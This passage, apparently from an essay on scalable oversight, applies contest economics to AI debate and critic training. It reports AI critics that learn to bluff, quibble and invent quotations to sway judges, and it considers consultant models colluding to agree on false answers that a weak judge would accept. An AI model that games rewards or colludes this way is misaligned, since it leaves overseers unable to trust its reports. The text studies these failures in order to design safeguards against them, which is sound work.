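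Caps have another drawback if the judge is biased. In *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006), a cap always helps the lobbyist whose position the politician already prefers. If a judge already favors a wrong answer, a strict word limit may likewise leave the critic too little room to change the judge's mind.

Some caps let contestants exceed them for a penalty. In a reply to a comment by Kaplan and Wettstein, Che and Gale (2006) report that such a cap has no effect on lobbying expenditure. Lobbying becomes more expensive, so lobbyists do less of it but spend as much as before. The word limit in the debate training was a cap of this kind, since the penalty grew with the number of excess words. It could still help the judge, who benefits from a shorter critique even if the critic loses as much reward as before.

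### Prizes, rank and sabotage

When pay depends on relative performance, a worker can gain by making a colleague do worse. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, used this to explain why a firm might narrow the pay gaps between its workers. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, write a contestant's expected payoff as

*w*₂ + *p*Δ*w* − *c*,

where *w*₂ is the loser's prize, Δ*w* is how much more the winner gets, *p* is the chance of winning and *c* is the cost of the contestant's effort and sabotage. Harming a rival raises *p* just as improving one's own work does, and the gain from either is proportional to Δ*w*.

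Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. An extra unit of honest work costs a contestant 2 and raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, while a unit of sabotage costs 3 and raises it by 4. Both are worth doing, because the work brings in 5 on average and the sabotage 4. If the loser gets 40, the gap between the prizes shrinks to 60. Work then brings in 3, still more than its cost, but sabotage brings in only 2.4, less than its cost. If the gap shrinks to 30, work brings in only 1.5, so even honest work is not worth doing. Lazear therefore concludes that narrowing the pay gap somewhat is efficient.

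In the laboratory experiment in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, wider pay gaps increased both effort and sabotage. Participants sabotaged each other less when it was called sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler's review cites a survey of Australian employees, who helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. The review also reports that contestants mostly sabotage the most able rival, and that the prospect of sabotage discourages productive effort. If several AI systems competed for one top rank, they might therefore direct most of their spurious criticism at the best answer.

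A critic's job is to attack, so an overseer has to distinguish attacks on false claims from attacks on true ones. A smaller gap between the prizes for winning and losing discourages both. But it may have no effect in training, because some procedures rescale rewards before the model learns from them. In the red-teaming runs that Tava studied, for example, dividing by the standard deviation would give a success the same weight whether it earned 1 or 0.5. The size of the gap would then matter only relative to other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty.

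A contest could make this distinction by rewarding critics for moving the judge towards the truth, as in a market scoring rule. Suppose the judge thinks a wrong answer is 70% likely to be correct, and a critique lowers this to 40%. The judge's probability that the answer is wrong rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so the critic earns ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. If the answer were right, the critic would lose 0.56 for the same shift. A second critic who repeats the objection without changing the judge's mind earns nothing.

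This rule requires known answers, and models may learn slowly from it. Google DeepMind's researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, but the critic made little progress. *MADA-RL* (2026) trained small models to solve problems in groups and gave each model credit for its own contribution. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed this credit, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance with ten training runs per model.

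### Letting a critic agree

A critic that always has to object must invent a flaw when the answer is right. In the programming and logic experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with the proposer, and both could win. But such a critic may stop looking for errors. If 60% of answers are correct, a critic that approves all of them is right 60% of the time without checking any of them.

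The reward, and not only the instructions, has to leave the critic free to agree. In the 2026 training experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the critic stopped confirming correct solutions despite its instructions, because it earned rewards only for votes against the solution. The researchers also tried a prompt telling the critic that, if it found no error, it should withhold approval and point the judge to the part that most needed checking. The critic trained with that prompt learned to quibble too.

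Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution 90% of the time when the critic agrees and 75% of the time when it quibbles. A critic rewarded when the judge rejects the solution then averages 0.10 for agreeing and 0.25 for quibbling, whatever its instructions are. Allowing draws did not solve the problem either, since debates with draws did at best as well as training without a critic in preliminary runs.

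An overseer could instead reward the critic for being right on a set of questions with known answers, and plant enough errors in the set that a critic who approved everything would earn little. The critic would then have a reason to search for errors and to admit when it found none.

### Charging losers and charging for false claims

In England, the loser of a civil case usually pays much of the winner's legal costs. This discourages people from bringing weak cases, but it can raise spending on the cases that go to trial. Consider Tullock's raffle, where a litigant who spends *x* against an opponent's *y* loses with probability *y*/(*x* + *y*). If the loser pays both sides' costs, the litigant's expected bill is

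*y*/(*x* + *y*) · (*x* + *y*) = *y*.

The litigant's own spending no longer affects its expected bill but still raises its chance of winning, so neither side has a reason to stop spending more. A partial version of the rule also raises spending. With a prize of 100, each litigant spends 25 when both pay their own costs and 50 when the loser reimburses half of the winner's costs.

Loser-pays rules could cause the same problem in AI debate if only the loser were penalized for length. A penalty for each refuted claim is better targeted, because it depends on what a debater said and not on who won. For instance, critics invented quotations when the judge was weak, and a program could check for these.

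The penalty for a rejected objection has to outweigh the gain from bluffing. If a bluff adds 0.2 to the critic's expected reward and a check exposes it 30% of the time, the penalty must exceed 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If the check also wrongly rejects 5% of honest objections, the critic loses about 0.03 on average for each honest objection, which seems tolerable. But a judge who wrongly rejects 30% of honest objections would penalise them as heavily as bluffs, and the critic would learn not to report subtle errors that are hard to prove. The penalty therefore works best for claims that someone can check reliably.

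### Limiting the number of contestants

Adding critics to a contest pushes their combined spending towards the full value of the prize, but it can also uncover more errors. If each critic has an independent 40% chance of spotting a flaw, two critics will find it 64% of the time and five will find it 92% of the time, though the fifth adds only 5 percentage points.

False alarms accumulate as well. If five critics each wrongly object to 5% of correct answers, and their mistakes are independent, about 23% of correct answers will draw at least one false objection. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same errors, so they find fewer flaws than independent critics would at the same cost. An overseer who can afford a second critic should therefore look first for a different model.

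### Searching in turn

Beniers and colleagues studied whether advocates should search for evidence at the same time or one after the other. Suppose a proposal has an advantage with probability 50% and, independently, a disadvantage with the same probability. One advocate looks for the advantage and the other for the disadvantage. A search costs 1 and finds existing evidence 80% of the time, so the first attempt succeeds 40% of the time. A failed attempt makes it less likely that the evidence exists, so a second attempt succeeds only 13% of the time.

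If both advocates search at the same time and one finds something early, the other can at best bring the decision back to the status quo. To keep the other advocate searching, the decision maker must therefore pay them when the status quo prevails. This is expensive because the status quo can also prevail when an advocate has done nothing.

When the advocates take turns, the second one's pay can depend on what the first one found. The second earns a bonus for restoring the status quo if the first found evidence, or for moving the decision the other way if the first found nothing. The table applies the formulas for these bonuses to the example.

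| Arrangement | Periods needed | Chance that each advocate finds evidence | Average cost of the work | Average total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, up to two searches each | 2 | 48% | 3.2 | 15 |
| In turn, one search each | 2 | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| In turn, up to two searches each | 4 | 48% | 3.2 | 7.2 |

Taking turns saves money but yields less evidence or takes longer. The savings matter little to an AI developer, but making pay depend on earlier findings can be useful. For example, a developer could reward a second critic only for errors that the first one missed.

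Moving in sequence can also favour whoever speaks last. Carro and colleagues avoided this by having both debaters write at the same time in each round. An overseer could combine the two approaches by having critics search in turn and then submit their closing statements at the same time.

### Resolving disagreements together

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the contest with a joint search for the truth. Two AI consultants first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

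The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two consultants initially got right. They used two pairs of consultants, two judges and three sets of questions. The table gives the average accuracy across the 12 combinations.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two consultants advising independently | 57.0% |
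| Collaborative disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| More accurate consultant's first answer | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average and did better in 10 of the 12 combinations. Most of the gain came from one pair of consultants, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, for which the difference was 21.3 points, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With the second pair, collaboration helped the weakest judges most, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate.

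The judge contributed very little to these results. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and where the researchers measured it, GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. More than a third of those shared answers were wrong, even though one consultant had started with the right answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

The method assumes that the consultants follow their instructions and reason honestly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and consider debate similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. But collaboration seems easier to defeat. Two colluding consultants would only have to agree on a false answer, and a judge who accepts nearly every agreement would accept that one too. In a debate, each system is rewarded for exposing the other, although copies of one model might still collude.

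Training could produce the same failure without any plan to deceive. If the consultants earned a reward whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, they would learn to agree on whatever answer the judge would accept. Jiang and colleagues instructed consultants to be more or less agreeable, which hardly changed accuracy, but they did not train the models, and an instruction is a much weaker pressure than a reward.

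Models with good reason to be honest could still collaborate first to narrow a dispute. To guard against collusion, an overseer could pair models from different developers, include questions with known answers, and have a separately rewarded critic challenge a random sample of the points the models agree on.

### Testing the rules

Theory alone cannot settle which rules to use. Sorokin and Matros show that several familiar results about contests depend on the assumption that a leader's effort makes the trailing player's effort less effective. In their model, an organiser who wants the most effort should reveal nothing about the rivals' costs if that assumption holds, but everything if the leader's effort makes the trailing player's more effective. An overseer seldom knows in advance which of these will be true of a debate.

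A test should start by giving a single unopposed system as much computation as the whole contest uses. The system could use it for longer reasoning or for several attempts followed by a vote. The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. In Jiang and colleagues' results, debate looks 30 points better than the judge alone but 8 points worse than two independent advisers.

The overseer can then remove one round at a time and see whether the verdicts get worse. The results may not carry over to other settings. Removing rebuttals made no measurable difference to Elasky and colleagues' judges, but removing discussion rounds or group members significantly lowered accuracy in *MADA-RL*.

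Each debate should also run twice, with the speaking order reversed the second time. If the judge is right 70% of the time when the correct side speaks last and 50% when it speaks first, the speaking order accounts for the 20-point difference. The average, 60%, is a fairer measure of the judge's accuracy. Swapping the answers that the models defend similarly shows whether the judge is responding to the arguments or to one model's style.

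During training, the overseer should check rewards against the known answers to a sample of questions kept out of the training data. Rising rewards are a warning sign if accuracy on the sample is flat or falling. The sample has to be fairly large. If a judge passes 20% of wrong answers at first and 30% later, the overseer needs about 290 wrong answers from each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

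Finally, the contestants should face opponents they did not train against. Kenton and colleagues paired each saved version of the generator with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The generator improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, with no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. Because all these opponents came from one training run, they probably behaved alike in many ways. A harder test would use critics from another run or another developer, or train a new attacker against the finished system.

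### A worked audit

The numbers in this audit are invented. An overseer has 1,000 answers, 400 of them wrong. Without help, the judge passes 120 of the wrong answers. It passes 80 after one critique and 78 after two more rounds. The critique uses one unit of computation per answer, as does each later round.

| Stage | Wrong answers passed | Additional errors caught | Additional cost | Cost per error caught |
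|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 120 | | | |
| One critique | 80 | 40 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Two more rounds | 78 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The first critique is worthwhile if catching an error is worth more than 25 units to the overseer, and the later rounds only if it is worth more than 1,000. If other answers are still waiting for a first critique, the 2,000 units spent on later rounds could instead cover 2,000 of those answers and would catch about 80 errors, assuming first critiques keep catching errors at the same rate.

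The overseer could also reserve the later rounds for difficult cases. Suppose the judge's votes were split on 150 answers, and these include both of the remaining errors that the later rounds can catch. Running the two rounds on only those answers would use 300 units, or 150 per error caught.

The table leaves out correct answers that the judge rejects. If the critique made the judge reject 30 more of the 600 correct answers, the overseer would have to weigh those against the 40 errors caught. Chance could also easily explain the two errors caught by the later rounds, for example if those rounds corrected six verdicts on wrong answers and reversed four that had been right.

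### When later rounds matter in training

Later rounds may influence how a critic behaves even if they rarely change a verdict. Suppose a critic scores 0.2 on average by conceding that a solution is correct. A bluff scores 0.4 if the proposer cannot reply, but only 0.1 if the proposer can. With a reply, the critic does better by conceding and may learn to stop bluffing. Removing the reply after training would then make little difference, because there would be few bluffs to expose, but removing it during training would make bluffing score higher than conceding again.

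There is little evidence for this kind of deterrence. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, letting the generator reply made training more successful, but the critic kept bluffing much as before. The benefit therefore seems to have come from better verdicts during training. To measure the full effect, an overseer would need to train one system with the later rounds and another without them, then test both on questions with known answers.

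If the threat does matter, the overseer doesn't need to carry it out every time. The proposer could reply in a random share of debates, chosen after the critic has spoken. With the rewards above, that share would have to exceed two-thirds to make bluffing unprofitable. If each reply exposed a bluff 90% of the time and the critic received a penalty of 2 for each exposed bluff, a reply in one debate in ten would be enough. Running both later rounds on a tenth of the audited answers would take 200 units instead of 2,000.
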